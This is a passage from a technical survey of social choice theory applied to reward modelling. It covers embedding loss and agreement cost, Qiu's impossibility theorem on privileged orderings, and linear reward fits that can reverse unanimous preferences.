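where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence for a choice between two options. The first term, the *embedding loss*, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the *agreement cost*, is the further loss because one score per response can't match the shares that remain.

The split is exact because log(p/q) = log(p/p̃) + log(p̃/q). Neither p̃ nor q varies among pairs that the representation can't distinguish, so we can replace p with its average, p̃, in the second part.

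Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A coarse representation that gives all three responses the same description makes every comparison look like a tie, so p̃ = 1/2. The embedding loss is then

(2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057.

The agreement cost is zero, because equal scores predict a tie.

A full representation gives each response its own description, which removes the embedding loss. But no scores can fit the cycle. Predicting a two-thirds majority for A over B requires A's score to exceed B's by log 2, about 0.69, and the same holds for B over C and C over A. These three gaps would add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the agreement cost is 0.057.

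The next table compares the cycle with a case that one score per response can fit. In that case, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. Each loss is an average over the three pairs of different responses.

| Preferences | Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Same for all three | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Cycle | Different for each | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
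| Consistent ranking | Same for all three | 0.102 | 0 | 0.102 |
| Consistent ranking | Different for each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the cycle, the richer representation only moves the loss from one term to the other. The coarse representation keeps the cycle out of the reward model but doesn't resolve the annotators' disagreement.

### Whether an intermediate representation is best

Dong, Yu and Poupart argue that a richer representation lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, and they report that the sum of the two is often lowest at an intermediate size. If this held for the best reward available at each size, developers would have a reason to limit the size of a reward model's representation even with unlimited data.

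Representations are *nested* if each richer one keeps all the information in the one before. If they are nested and the model can turn a representation into any score, a richer representation cannot raise the lowest achievable loss on the whole population. The model can ignore the extra information, so any reward that the coarse representation allows is still available. The agreement cost of the best reward may rise, but never by more than the embedding loss falls.

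The paper's mathematical result doesn't contradict this, because it applies to a restricted class of rewards, R_d, where d is the number of coordinates in the representation. For each pair of responses, the predicted share must lie between η_d and 1 − η_d, and these limits depend on the representation. A reward allowed at one value of d may therefore be excluded at the next, so the best loss within R_d could rise as d increases, even though the best loss without these limits could not.

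The result is also only a lower bound on the excess loss, and a lower bound can rise while the loss itself stays still. It has the form

excess loss ≥ K − (b − 2)e,

where K depends on how common and how strong the cycles are, e is the average of (p − p̃)², and b is at least 24. As the representation gets richer, e falls and the bound rises.

For the cycle above, the bound rises from about −0.41 at the coarse representation to no more than 0.003 at the full one, when the margin is chosen to make the bound strongest at the full representation. The negative bound is uninformative because the excess loss can never be negative. The actual loss is about 0.038 in both cases. This is lower than 0.057 because the paper's formulas draw the two responses independently, so a third of pairs contain the same response twice and add no loss.

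### What the experiments measured

Dong, Yu and Poupart tested the trade-off on one synthetic dataset and three real ones. The synthetic data included random noise and several types of annotator, who shared a common ranking but also had preferences that could create cycles when pooled. The representation was a binary code, and the experiment varied how many of its digits the reward model could use.

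The real data were joke ratings from Jester, rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench's human judgements of conversations with language models. Sentence transformers, a type of pretrained language model, supplied the representations. On each dataset, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

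The researchers fitted rewards in two ways, which need different explanations. In the reward-model version, they grouped responses with the same representation and fitted one score per group. The synthetic codes were nested, so an exact fit could not have produced a rising total.

The appendix describes a fit by gradient descent, with a step size that started at 0.05 and shrank over time. With more groups, each score has less influence on the average loss and may move more slowly, so the fit may have stopped too early. If so, this is an optimisation error that longer training could remove. Random error in the synthetic estimates is another possible explanation. The same argument applies to the real datasets if their representations were also nested.

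The second version used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO policy implies a reward for each response, based on how much training changed the response's probability. Here the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, instead of refitting them at each size.

A finer representation can then reveal errors that averaging had hidden. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two responses, but the policy implies rewards that differ by 2. If the representation merges the responses, they have the same average reward, so the excess loss is zero. If it separates them, the model predicts an 88% majority for one, and the excess loss on that pair is 0.43. Refitting would bring this loss back to zero, so a minimum in these curves may reflect only the size of one particular policy's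 errors.

Overfitting could also make an intermediate size best, for the reasons Qiu's bound describes. But the experiments on real data measured losses on the full dataset, not on held-back comparisons, so they weren't designed to detect overfitting. A developer with few comparisons may still have good reason to prefer a smaller representation. Testing each size on held-back comparisons, after fitting the rewards fully, would show whether this is so.

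A further experiment alternated between fitting the reward and making highly rewarded responses more common. Over ten rounds, the embedding loss and the total excess loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension. This shows that a representation that was adequate at the start can become less so as training shifts the model towards other responses. It doesn't show that a richer representation is worse either, because each round changed which responses the loss was averaged over.

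The two terms are still useful for diagnosing a reward model. If the embedding loss is large, a richer representation may help. If most of the loss is agreement cost after a full fit, as in the cycle with separate descriptions, adding detail about the responses will not reduce it. A model that predicts each comparison separately could match all three two-thirds majorities, but it would not rank the responses.

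## When the shape of the feasible set makes fair aggregation impossible

Suppose a supermarket will pay for a new bus route only if the town also accepts a car park. All 100 residents want the bus route and none of them wants the car park. The town can only take both or neither, so it has to go against a unanimous view on one of the two questions, whatever rule it uses.

Qiu therefore restates the Pareto condition to compare feasible packages that differ in their answer to only one question. If everyone prefers the first package's answer to that question, the rule must not return the second package. Since the rule is based on only a sample of preferences, the condition allows a chance of error, which must shrink exponentially as the sample grows.

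If everyone in the original town wanted all three projects, the condition would rule out building only the library, because the library and the bus route together are feasible. It wouldn't require the third project.

The condition places no limits on the rule when no two feasible packages differ on exactly one question. If only (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, yes) are feasible, a rule that always built the library would satisfy the condition even if every resident wanted the other package.

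### Privileged orderings

When an issue has more than two outcomes, each package contains a ranking of the outcomes for every issue. Qiu describes the shape of the feasible set by the changes that always keep a feasible package feasible. On a given issue, the order "c above c′" is *privileged* if every feasible package that ranks c′ above c stays feasible when the two outcomes swap places and nothing else changes.

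His example is a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of three defendants. A is charged with a $5,000 burglary, B with a $50,000 burglary, and C with an unrelated fraud. The jury considers it unfair to punish A more harshly than B. To make this exact, suppose A's top-ranked outcome can never be harsher than B's. This leaves 24 of the 36 combinations of rankings for A and B, and all six rankings for C, so there are 144 feasible packages.

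Moving a milder outcome up A's ranking never breaks the fairness rule, but moving a harsher one up can. The reverse is true for B. The *privilege graph* of an issue records this with an arrow from c to c′ whenever "c above c′" is privileged.

| Defendant | Arrows | Cycle of three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A | acquittal → service, service → prison, acquittal → prison | No |
| B | prison → service, service → acquittal, prison → acquittal | No |
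| C | All six possible arrows | Yes |

Default outcomes also create arrows. If an earlier trial sentenced B to community service and the jury can always keep that sentence, arrows may run from community service to the other two outcomes.

Qiu suggests that pretraining gives language models similar tendencies, such as treating like cases alike or returning to a default, and that these tendencies limit what later training can achieve. He calls privileged orderings an approximation here because a model's tendencies are probabilistic. He doesn't construct the graph of an actual model.

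### A cycle of three outcomes

Qiu's theorem uses two more conditions, which apply only to pairs of outcomes with arrows in both directions:

- *Independence*: if two populations divide between c and c′ in the same proportions, the rule puts c and c′ in the same order for both.
- *Convergence*: if a population is not evenly divided between c and c′, the rule settles on one order.

Both must hold with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The sample doesn't identify who gave which answer, so it automatically meets a further condition, that no group smaller than half the population can dictate the order of a pair in both directions.

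The *strong representative impossibility theorem* states that no rule satisfies the Pareto, independence and convergence conditions for every population if any issue's privilege graph contains a cycle of three or more outcomes. The jury therefore has no such rule. C creates a cycle because the jury can choose its ranking freely, while A and B, whose outcomes limit each other, create none. If every combination of rankings is feasible, every issue with at least three outcomes has a cycle, and the result is a version of Arrow's theorem. The same obstacle would arise for a language model that could learn any ranking of three responses without changing its other behaviour.

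The proof starts with three outcomes u, v and w that have arrows in every direction. Let two thirds of the population prefer u to v and one third prefer v to u. Convergence forces the rule to side with one group. Suppose it sides with the two thirds.

Power over one pair then spreads to the others, much as in the proof of Arrow's theorem. The proof differs at the step where everyone prefers v to w and the Pareto condition has to put v above w. This step needs the arrow from v to w, which guarantees that any package with w above v has a feasible replacement with the two swapped. Without the arrow, the replacement might not be feasible, and the proof could not continue.

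Now divide the population as follows:

| Share of the population | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2/9 | u, v, w |
| 4/9 | w, u, v |
| 3/9 | v, w, u |

Two thirds prefer u to v, so the rule puts u above v. It must then put w either below u or above v. If w is below u, the group of two ninths has prevailed against everyone else. If w is above v, the group of four ninths has. Either way, a group smaller than half prevails on one pair, and by the earlier argument it prevails on every pair. But a separate group of the same size could hold the opposite view, and the rule would have to side with both groups, which is a contradiction. If the rule had sided with the one third at the start, the same contradiction would have followed immediately.

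Once the graph is built, standard algorithms can quickly check it for cycles, in time proportional to the number of outcomes and arrows. Arrows from u to v and from v to w imply an arrow from u to w, so any cycle has arrows in both directions between every pair of its members. Building the graph can be much harder, because each arrow is a claim about every feasible package. The jury could check all 144 packages, but a developer can't list every policy that training might produce.

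The converse result is weaker. For any graph without such a cycle, Qiu constructs at least one feasible set whose graph includes all the arrows of the original, and a rule that meets all the conditions. With four outcomes, the set might contain the four rankings that put p and q, in either order, above r and s, in either order. Majority votes can then settle the order of each pair. But different feasible sets can have the same graph, and it remains open whether a suitable rule exists for all of them.

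For A and B alone, such a rule does exist. Neither defendant has a pair of outcomes with arrows in both directions, so independence and convergence don't apply. The jury can choose the feasible package that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons in the sample. Swapping two outcomes into the order that everyone prefers always raises the number of agreements, so the rule meets the Pareto condition. The unresolved cases are those where some pairs can move freely but no three outcomes can.

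### Yes/no packages that force a dictatorship

A yes/no question has only two outcomes, so Qiu's theorem never applies to it. Older impossibility results do cover yes/no packages, because they use a stronger independence condition, which requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on people's answers to that question. Direct scoring violates this condition, since whether the town builds the playground depends on how many people want the bus route.

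In *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, Dokow and Holzman (2010) determine exactly which feasible sets allow only a dictatorship under this condition and unanimity, which requires the group to adopt any package that everyone submits. They also require every ballot to be feasible, so no resident could ask for a bus route without a car park. The table applies their result to the town's three projects.

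| Feasible packages | Number of packages | Rules that meet the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 8 | Majority vote on each project, among others |
| At most two projects | 7 | Build each project that more than two thirds want, among others |
| One or two projects | 6 | Dictatorship only |
| An odd number of projects | 4 | Dictatorship and other parity rules |
| Exactly one project | 3 | Dictatorship only |
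| Only (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, yes) | 2 | Majority vote on each project, among others |

The number of feasible outcomes evidently doesn't determine by itself whether fair aggregation is possible. Removing the option of building nothing from the seven affordable packages forces a dictatorship. The six that remain have the same structure as the six strict rankings of three candidates. If the three yes-or-no decisions are read as whether A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the two excluded packages, all yes and all no, are the two cycles.

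Dokow and Holzman test a set by looking for *minimal conflicts*, which are combinations of answers that can't occur together although any smaller part of the combination can. In the town with six packages, the minimal conflicts are yes to all three projects and no to all three. An arrow runs from one answer to another if the first forces the second when the remaining answers in a minimal conflict are held fixed. For instance, if the town builds the playground, building the library forces it to reject the bus route. A set is *totally blocked* if a chain of arrows leads from every answer to every other answer, including its opposite.

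If an arrow runs from one decision to another, a group with the power to force the first can also force the second. Suppose a group can get the library built when everyone else opposes it. Its members vote for the library and the playground, and everyone else votes for the bus route and the playground. The library wins by assumption, and the playground wins unanimously. The town can't afford all three, so the group must also have blocked the bus route. In the town that has to build at least one project, rejecting all three is infeasible. This gives arrows in the other direction, so a group that can block a project can also get one built.

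A group with such power can then be reduced to one person. If one part of the group opposes only the library, the other part opposes only the bus route, and everyone outside the group opposes only the playground, then the playground wins because the whole group backs it. If neither part could prevail alone, all three projects would win, which is infeasible. So one part can prevail alone. Repeating this division, starting with the whole population, leaves a single person who can prevail on any question when everyone else disagrees.

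That person is a dictator unless gaining allies can make them lose. Dokow and Holzman show that allies can have this effect only in an *affine* set, where every constraint fixes whether the number of yeses among certain answers is odd or even. They prove that dictatorship is the only possible rule exactly when the set is totally blocked and not affine.

When the town must build an odd number of projects, three voters could approve each project that an odd number of them support. If each names a different project, all three are built. But a project with one supporter would be rejected if it gained a second. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from dictatorship "narrow and unattractive", and Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, rule it out by requiring that extra support for an answer never cause it to be rejected. Under that requirement, dictatorship is the only rule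 exactly when the feasible set is totally blocked.

The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of outcomes. In the breach-of-contract case, where liability means that there was both an action and an obligation, the court can follow an independent rule under which the answer to a question is yes only when all the judges say yes. If the court must also decide a fourth question, whether there was at least one of the two, it still has only four consistent sets of findings, but Dokow and Holzman show that dictatorship is then the only option.

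Changing the questions can also remove an impossibility. When people may rank options as equal, Nehring and Puppe replace pairwise comparisons with questions about each group of options, asking whether the group contains exactly the options that are no better than some option. For a voter who ranks A above B above C, the answer is yes for {C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Majority answers to these questions always form a consistent ranking, but that ranking may contain little information. If three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, only {A, B, C} has a majority, so all three options tie. If an option D is added immediately below A on every ballot, all four tie, although every voter prefers A to D. Nehring and Puppe leave readers to judge whether this solves Arrow's problem.

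Endriss and Grandi prove a related theorem for networks of pairwise comparisons, where requirements such as transitivity can force rule by a fixed group or by one person. *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (Szegedy and Xu, 2015) extends the classification to questions with more than two possible answers.

### When majority voting always works

A feasible set is a *median space* if taking the majority answer on each question from any three of its packages always gives another package in the set. Nehring and Puppe show that this holds exactly when every minimal conflict involves only two answers. If ballots and the outcome must meet the same limits, an organiser can use majority voting on every question exactly when the set is a median space and the number of voters is odd.

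Suppose the town may build a café or a playground only next to a new library. The two minimal conflicts, a café without a library and a playground without a library, each involve two answers, so majority voting on each project cannot produce an infeasible package. If one majority supported the café and another opposed the library, at least one voter would belong to both, and that voter's ballot would be infeasible. The seven packages with at most two projects, however, are not a median space. In the earlier example, three councillors each back a different pair, so all three projects win a majority and the resulting package is infeasible.

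Outside median spaces, any rule of this kind that treats all questions alike, and yes and no alike, is a dictatorship. Some of these sets still allow rules that treat all people equally. Nehring and Puppe look for a *median point*, a feasible package that contains at most one answer from each minimal conflict. The group can then keep each answer in that package unless everyone votes against that answer. When the town can afford at most two projects, building nothing is a median point, so the town could adopt the rule that a project is approved only if everyone supports it.

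The town can usually require less than unanimity. If it can build at most two projects and nobody may vote for more than two, three projects can't all have the support of more than two thirds of the voters, so the town can approve every project above that threshold. Nehring and Puppe's formula shows that no lower common threshold always keeps the result within the limit. When the town can build at most ten of 40 projects, the corresponding threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

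Independence can therefore be expensive. In the original town, where support for the projects is 70%, 60% and 55%, the two-thirds rule would build only the library, for 51.7% agreement. Direct scoring builds the library and the bus route, for 58.3%. (The totals are low enough for every ballot to name at most two projects, as the threshold requires.)

A feasible set that isn't totally blocked may still not allow a fair rule. Suppose the town must build one or two of three projects and also decide whether to rename a street. It could decide the street name by majority vote, so one person need not decide everything, but under independence a dictator would still decide which projects to build.

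### Outcomes that vary continuously

Some decisions, such as where to put a kiosk, have infinitely many possible outcomes. In *Solving the Social Choice Problem Under Equality Constraints* (Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites, 2017), each person names a favourite point, and a rule picks a point in the feasible set. The rule must treat everyone equally, pick a point if everyone names it, and be continuous, so that a tiny change in someone's favourite never makes the outcome jump.

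If the kiosk can go anywhere in a round park, the average of the favourite points works. It works for any *convex* set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the kiosk must stand on a circular path around a lake, the average may fall in the water, and no other rule works either.

Two residents are enough to show why. If one resident's favourite stays fixed while the other's moves once around the path, the outcome returns to its starting point, so it has gone around some whole number of times, d. The rule treats the residents equally, so moving both favourites around together takes the outcome around 2d times. But when both residents always name the same point, the outcome must go around exactly once, and 2d can't equal 1 because d is a whole number.

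Chichilnisky and Heal proved that, for a broad class of sets, a suitable rule exists exactly when each connected piece of the set can shrink continuously to a point within itself. This condition holds for a disc but not for a circle.

Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites turn this into a test for sets defined by equations. Under some technical assumptions, if all but one of the equations leave a bounded, connected set, a rule can exist only if the remaining equation fixes its quantity at the maximum or minimum on that set. On the surface of a globe, for example, requiring a latitude of 30° north fails the test because it leaves a circle, while requiring the maximum latitude passes and leaves only the North Pole. They prove that fixing the quantity at its maximum or minimum makes a rule possible for almost every function. But a typical function reaches its maximum at a single point, so usually only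 one outcome is feasible and the group has nothing to decide.

### Testing a feasible set

For yes/no packages, a designer who wants a rule that works question by question can run the following test:

1. List the minimal conflicts. If each involves only two answers, use majority voting on every question with an odd number of voters.
2. Otherwise, look for a package that contains at most one answer from each conflict. If there is one, use it as the default and require unanimity, or a high enough threshold, to depart from it.
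3. If there is no such package, draw the arrows between answers. If every answer leads to every other, the only rules are dictatorships and, for affine sets, parity rules. If not, check whether the available rules still let one person decide some of the questions.

The third step has a shortcut, because a set isn't totally blocked if at least one answer appears in no minimal conflict. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Non-dictatorial Aggregation* (2017), a set allows a non-dictatorial rule for some number of voters exactly when it allows one for two or three voters, so a designer doesn't need to check larger groups. For issues with three or more ranked outcomes, Qiu's test is to look for three outcomes that the designer can reorder freely without changing anything else.

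### Which condition to give up

If the feasible set makes fair aggregation impossible, the designer has to relax a condition or change the set. Dropping the Pareto condition would permit a rule that always returns the same package, whatever people want. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends the classifications of feasible sets to rules that need not respect unanimity, but a rule that can overrule everyone is hard to defend as representative.

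Without convergence, the jury could draw one sampled ranking for C at random and follow it. Everyone would have equal influence, and the chance that prison ranked above community service would equal the share of people who prefer prison to community service. But a different draw could give C a different sentence on the same evidence, however large the sample. Letting one person decide would avoid the randomness but would ignore everyone else.

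Relaxing independence is usually the least damaging choice. Nehring and Puppe defend the condition because question-by-question rules need little information and give the same result regardless of the order of the questions. Independence also helps prevent people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. But when a budget links the projects, support for the bus route is a good reason not to spend the money on the playground, and a rule that satisfies independence can't take that support into account when deciding on the playground.

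The remaining possibility is to change the feasible set. A town that must build one or two projects could restore the option of building nothing, so that it could use the two-thirds rule. But if each project had only 60% support, the town would build none of them.

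## When the collective ranking must come from a linear reward

A reward model that can compute only certain kinds of score can produce only some rankings of responses, which form its feasible set. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the case where the score must be a weighted sum of a response's features, which they call *linear social choice*. They show that in this setting, the standard way of fitting a reward model can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

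### The rankings that weights can produce

Each response c has d known features, x₁(c) to x_d(c), and its reward is

r(c) = θ₁x₁(c) + … + θ_d x_d(c).

Developers choose only the weights θ. A ranking is feasible if some choice of weights gives each response a strictly higher reward than the one ranked just below it. The model assumes that every annotator's ranking is feasible, as if each had a private set of weights.

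Suppose the three bears' porridge has one feature, its temperature, with cold at 0, warm at 1 and hot at 2. A positive weight gives the ranking hot, warm, cold and a negative weight gives the reverse, so only two of the six rankings are feasible. Baby bear's ranking (warm, hot, cold) is also the majority's, but it isn't feasible. Adding the square of the temperature as a second feature makes all six feasible. For example, with weights of 5 and −2, warm scores 3, hot scores 2 and cold scores 0.

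With two features, a ranking depends only on the direction of the weights. Any two responses swap places at two opposite directions, so as the weights turn through a full circle, the order of m responses changes at most m(m − 1) times, and at most m(m − 1) rankings are feasible. For ten responses, that is at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. With d features, the number of feasible rankings is at most m raised to a power proportional to d. For fixed d, this bound grows far more slowly than the number of all rankings.

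Ge and colleagues test whether a ranking is feasible with a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that computers can solve efficiently. It looks for weights that score each response at least 1 higher than the next one in the ranking. The margin of 1 excludes no feasible ranking, because multiplying all the weights by a large enough number widens every gap to at least 1. For Baby bear's ranking with temperature alone, the constraints are θ ≥ 2θ + 1 and 2θ ≥ 1. No weight satisfies both, because the first requires θ to be at most −1 and the second at least ½.

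### Unanimous and majority preferences

The study tests rules against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires a rule to respect every unanimous preference. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires it to return the ranking formed by the majority preferences between pairs, provided that those preferences contain no cycles or ties and the ranking is feasible.

The majority ranking can be infeasible even if every annotator's ranking is feasible. In an example with three features, the responses P₁, P₂ and P₃ each have a value of 1 on a different feature and 0 on the other two. N₁, N₂ and N₃ have −1 in place of the 1, and K is a compromise with ¼ on every feature. Each of three annotators cares mainly about a different feature.

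| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | P₁, K, P₂, P₃, N₃, N₂, N₁ |
| 2 | P₂, K, P₁, P₃, N₃, N₁, N₂ |
| 3 | P₃, K, P₁, P₂, N₂, N₁, N₃ |

The majority ranking is K, P₁, P₂, P₃, N₃, N₂, N₁, but no weights can put K first. If w is the largest absolute value among the weights, K scores at most ¾w, while another response scores w. Pairwise majority consistency therefore imposes no requirement here, even though K beats every other response by at least two votes to one.

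### Why separate scores respect unanimity

The failures that follow come from sharing weights between responses. In the idealised case where each response has its own reward, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, as described earlier. To see why, let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and σ(r(y) − r(z)) the share that the model predicts, with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). At the best fit, if one exists, a tiny change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged. Halpern and colleagues show that this requires

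average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y ≻ z),

where both averages run over all responses z, and a comparison of y with itself counts as a half. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side depends on r(y) in the same way for every response and always increases with it. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

Pareto optimality follows. If everyone prefers y to y′, then anyone who prefers y′ to a third response also prefers y to that response. So y beats each third response at least as often as y′ does. Since y also always beats y′, y has a higher Borda score.

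Pairwise majority consistency doesn't follow. In the earlier example with five voters, majorities rank the options a, b, c, but the Borda count puts b first. Bradley–Terry fitting therefore violates this axiom even when the rewards are unrestricted.

### How shared weights reverse a unanimous preference

Fitting a linear reward imposes one condition per weight instead of one per response. For each feature, the errors in the predicted shares, weighted by that feature's values, must sum to zero, but the error for any particular response need not be zero.

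The counterexample starts with three responses, whose features are (2, 1) for a, (1, 1) for b and (0, 0) for c. Suppose two thirds of annotators rank them a, b, c and one third rank them c, b, a. Because the loss is convex, the best reward for b is halfway between those for a and c, whatever the gap between them. The best Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.94 for a, 0.47 for b and 0 for c, so the weights are 0.47 and 0. Neither axiom fails, because these rewards produce the majority's ranking. But the second feature has no effect on the reward, even though annotators may care about it a lot.

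Now add c′, a near-copy of c with features (−0.01, 0.01). Suppose the majority's weights are (1, 2) and the minority's are (−1, 0). Both groups give c′ a score of 0.01 and c a score of 0, so everyone prefers c′. The best linear fit to all the comparisons has weights of about 0.33 and 0.21, which put c′ below c.

| Response | Borda score | Reward with separate scores | Reward with shared weights |
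|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.625 | 1.51 | 0.867 |
| b | 0.542 | 1.14 | 0.538 |
| c′ | 0.542 | 1.14 | −0.001 |
| c | 0.292 | 0 | 0 |

The linear fit violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority's ranking (a, b, c′, c) is feasible with weights of 1 and 2.

This happens because c and c′ are so similar that only large weights could separate them clearly. To put c′ a full point above c, θ₂ would have to exceed θ₁ by 100. At least one of the gaps between a, b and c would then be 33 points or more, which predicts near-certainty where annotators split two to one. That overconfidence would increase the loss far more than a better fit on the unanimous pair could reduce it, so the disputed comparisons almost entirely determine the weights.

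Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms fail for a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses. The loss must be able to fall below its value for a tie and be either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. For each loss, they choose a majority of a suitable size and add near-copies of all three responses. As the copies move closer to the originals, the best weights approach those of the three-response fit, so a suitably placed copy of c ends up on the wrong side.

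### Rules that use only majorities

One possible fix is to penalise the reward only for disagreeing with the majority on each pair. If the majority's ranking is feasible, multiplying the weights of a reward that produces it by ever larger numbers drives this loss to its minimum, so the rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality, and developers who keep only the winner of each comparison can only use rules of this kind.

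The proof extends the example with K to four features and nine responses, with K having a value of ⅕ on every feature. K beats every other response by a majority but again can't come first, so the rule must rank some response X above it. For each possible X, the proof constructs a group of five annotators who all rank K second and never rank X first, so all five prefer K to X. The pairwise majorities are the same in every group, so the rule returns the same ranking for all of them. In the group constructed for the X that this ranking places above K, the rule reverses a unanimous preference.

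Direct scoring, applied to rankings, chooses the feasible ranking that agrees with the most comparisons. This doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality either, because swapping two options into the order everyone prefers may give an infeasible ranking.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It works as follows:

1. Give each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses that it beats by a majority.
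2. List the pairs on which all annotators agree, and require the final ranking to respect them.
3. For first place, take the responses in order of their Copeland scores. For each one, use the linear programme to check whether some weights put it first while respecting the unanimous pairs, and choose the first response that passes.
4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then continue down the ranking.

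In the example with seven responses, the compromise K has the highest Copeland score, 6, but fails the check for first place. P₁ has the next highest score, 5, and passes because annotator 1 ranks it first. K then passes the check for second place, and P₂, P₃, N₃, N₂ and N₁ follow in that order.

If the majority's ranking is feasible, every check succeeds and the rule returns that ranking. It also puts a response first if a majority of annotators do, and moving the winner up someone's ranking never makes it lose. For m responses, the rule requires solving at most about m² linear programmes.

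Under the rule, two groups of annotators can produce the same ranking separately but a different one when combined. Linear direct scoring avoids this problem, but it would lose that advantage if it were required to respect unanimous pairs.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that every annotator's ranking is feasible. This assumption guarantees that at least one feasible ranking respects every unanimous preference. If all three bears agreed with Baby bear and temperature were the only feature, no response could pass the check for first place, and the rule would return nothing.

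### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, keep the usual loss and ask whether better data would restore Pareto optimality. They treat the principles in a constitution, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Three principles will all agree on a comparison more often than hundreds of annotators, so unanimity matters more here. If Pareto optimality failed, a response could be less helpful and more harmful than another and still get a higher reward.

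They describe the failure as a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights small, and the comparisons that influence them most are those in common directions and those between responses with very different features. In the four-response example, a and c are about 158 times as far apart as c′ and c.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality holds if at least two voters' weights point in different directions and the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Among weights of a given length, each voter's loss falls as the weights turn towards that voter's own. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, they could be turned closer to every voter's weights, reducing everyone's loss, so they couldn't have been the best fit. This guarantee also covers comparisons that aren't in the data.

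Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this puts c′ above c again, with scores of 0.02 and 0. But it also puts b above a, with scores of 1.67 and 1.41, although two thirds of annotators prefer a. Equal lengths alone don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the directions are still uneven.

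To balance the directions, developers could give rare ones more weight or collect more comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest both but don't prove that reweighting a finite dataset restores Pareto optimality. They do prove that balanced directions aren't enough when lengths vary, and that pairwise majority consistency can fail even in the ideal case. They doubt that developers should always want pairwise majority consistency. If there are only two types of voter, it requires the reward's weights to jump from one type's to the other's when the other type's share passes 50%.

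### Allowing exceptions to the linear reward

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and comparisons as they are. They add to each response's linear reward an adjustment, called *slack*, which can be positive or negative. Their method has three steps:

1. List the majority preferences. If they contain a cycle, order the responses by how many majority contests they lose, and drop the preferences that contradict this order. This never drops a unanimous preference, because the response that everyone prefers loses fewer contests.
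2. Solve one linear programme for the weights and slacks that respect every remaining preference by a fixed margin with the least total slack.
3. Keep only the weights, because a new response has no slack.

With the slacks, the reward satisfies both axioms for any set of annotators, but the weights alone may not. Minimizing the slack also doesn't always minimize the number of reversed comparisons. In one example with four responses and one annotator, this method's weights reverse four of the six comparisons, while other weights would reverse only two. A second version therefore adds a penalty whenever the weights alone fall short of the margin.

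The researchers tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to write statements for groups discussing a question. In each of the dataset's 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements. Each trial used 500 elections, and a fixed text-embedding model converted each of the 2,000 statements into 768 features.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed |
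|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Least slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These results show that Bradley–Terry fitting can reverse unanimous preferences in ordinary data as well as in constructed examples. They are weaker evidence that the new methods would rank new statements better, because the researchers measured the rates on the same comparisons they used to fit the weights. 500 rankings of four statements contain 1,500 comparisons between neighbours, only about two per weight, so the linear programmes may have matched some of them by luck. The new methods are also designed to match the direction of each majority, while the Bradley–Terry loss is designed to predict its size. A test on held-back elections would be fairer.

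Nasipuri and colleagues also point out an incorrect weight vector in the original proof that convex losses fail, but say the theorem still holds once the vector is corrected.

### What one comparison per person can reveal

Preference datasets often don't record who made each comparison, so developers can't tell which answers came from the same person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies what developers can learn if people's preferences are linear and developers can create comparisons between options that differ in any direction. One comparison per person is enough to estimate the average of people's weight vectors, once each is scaled to the same length, but not to learn how people differ.

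Suppose one population is split evenly between people with weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a second is split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any single comparison splits both populations evenly. But if each person compares two responses whose features differ by (2, 1), and then two that differ by (2, −1), everyone in the first population prefers the first response both times or the second both times, while everyone in the second population switches. More generally, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of weights.

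Leximax Copeland could in principle work with single comparisons, because it needs only the majorities and the unanimous pairs. But a sample can never prove that a preference is unanimous, since the next person might disagree.

### Learned features and trained policies

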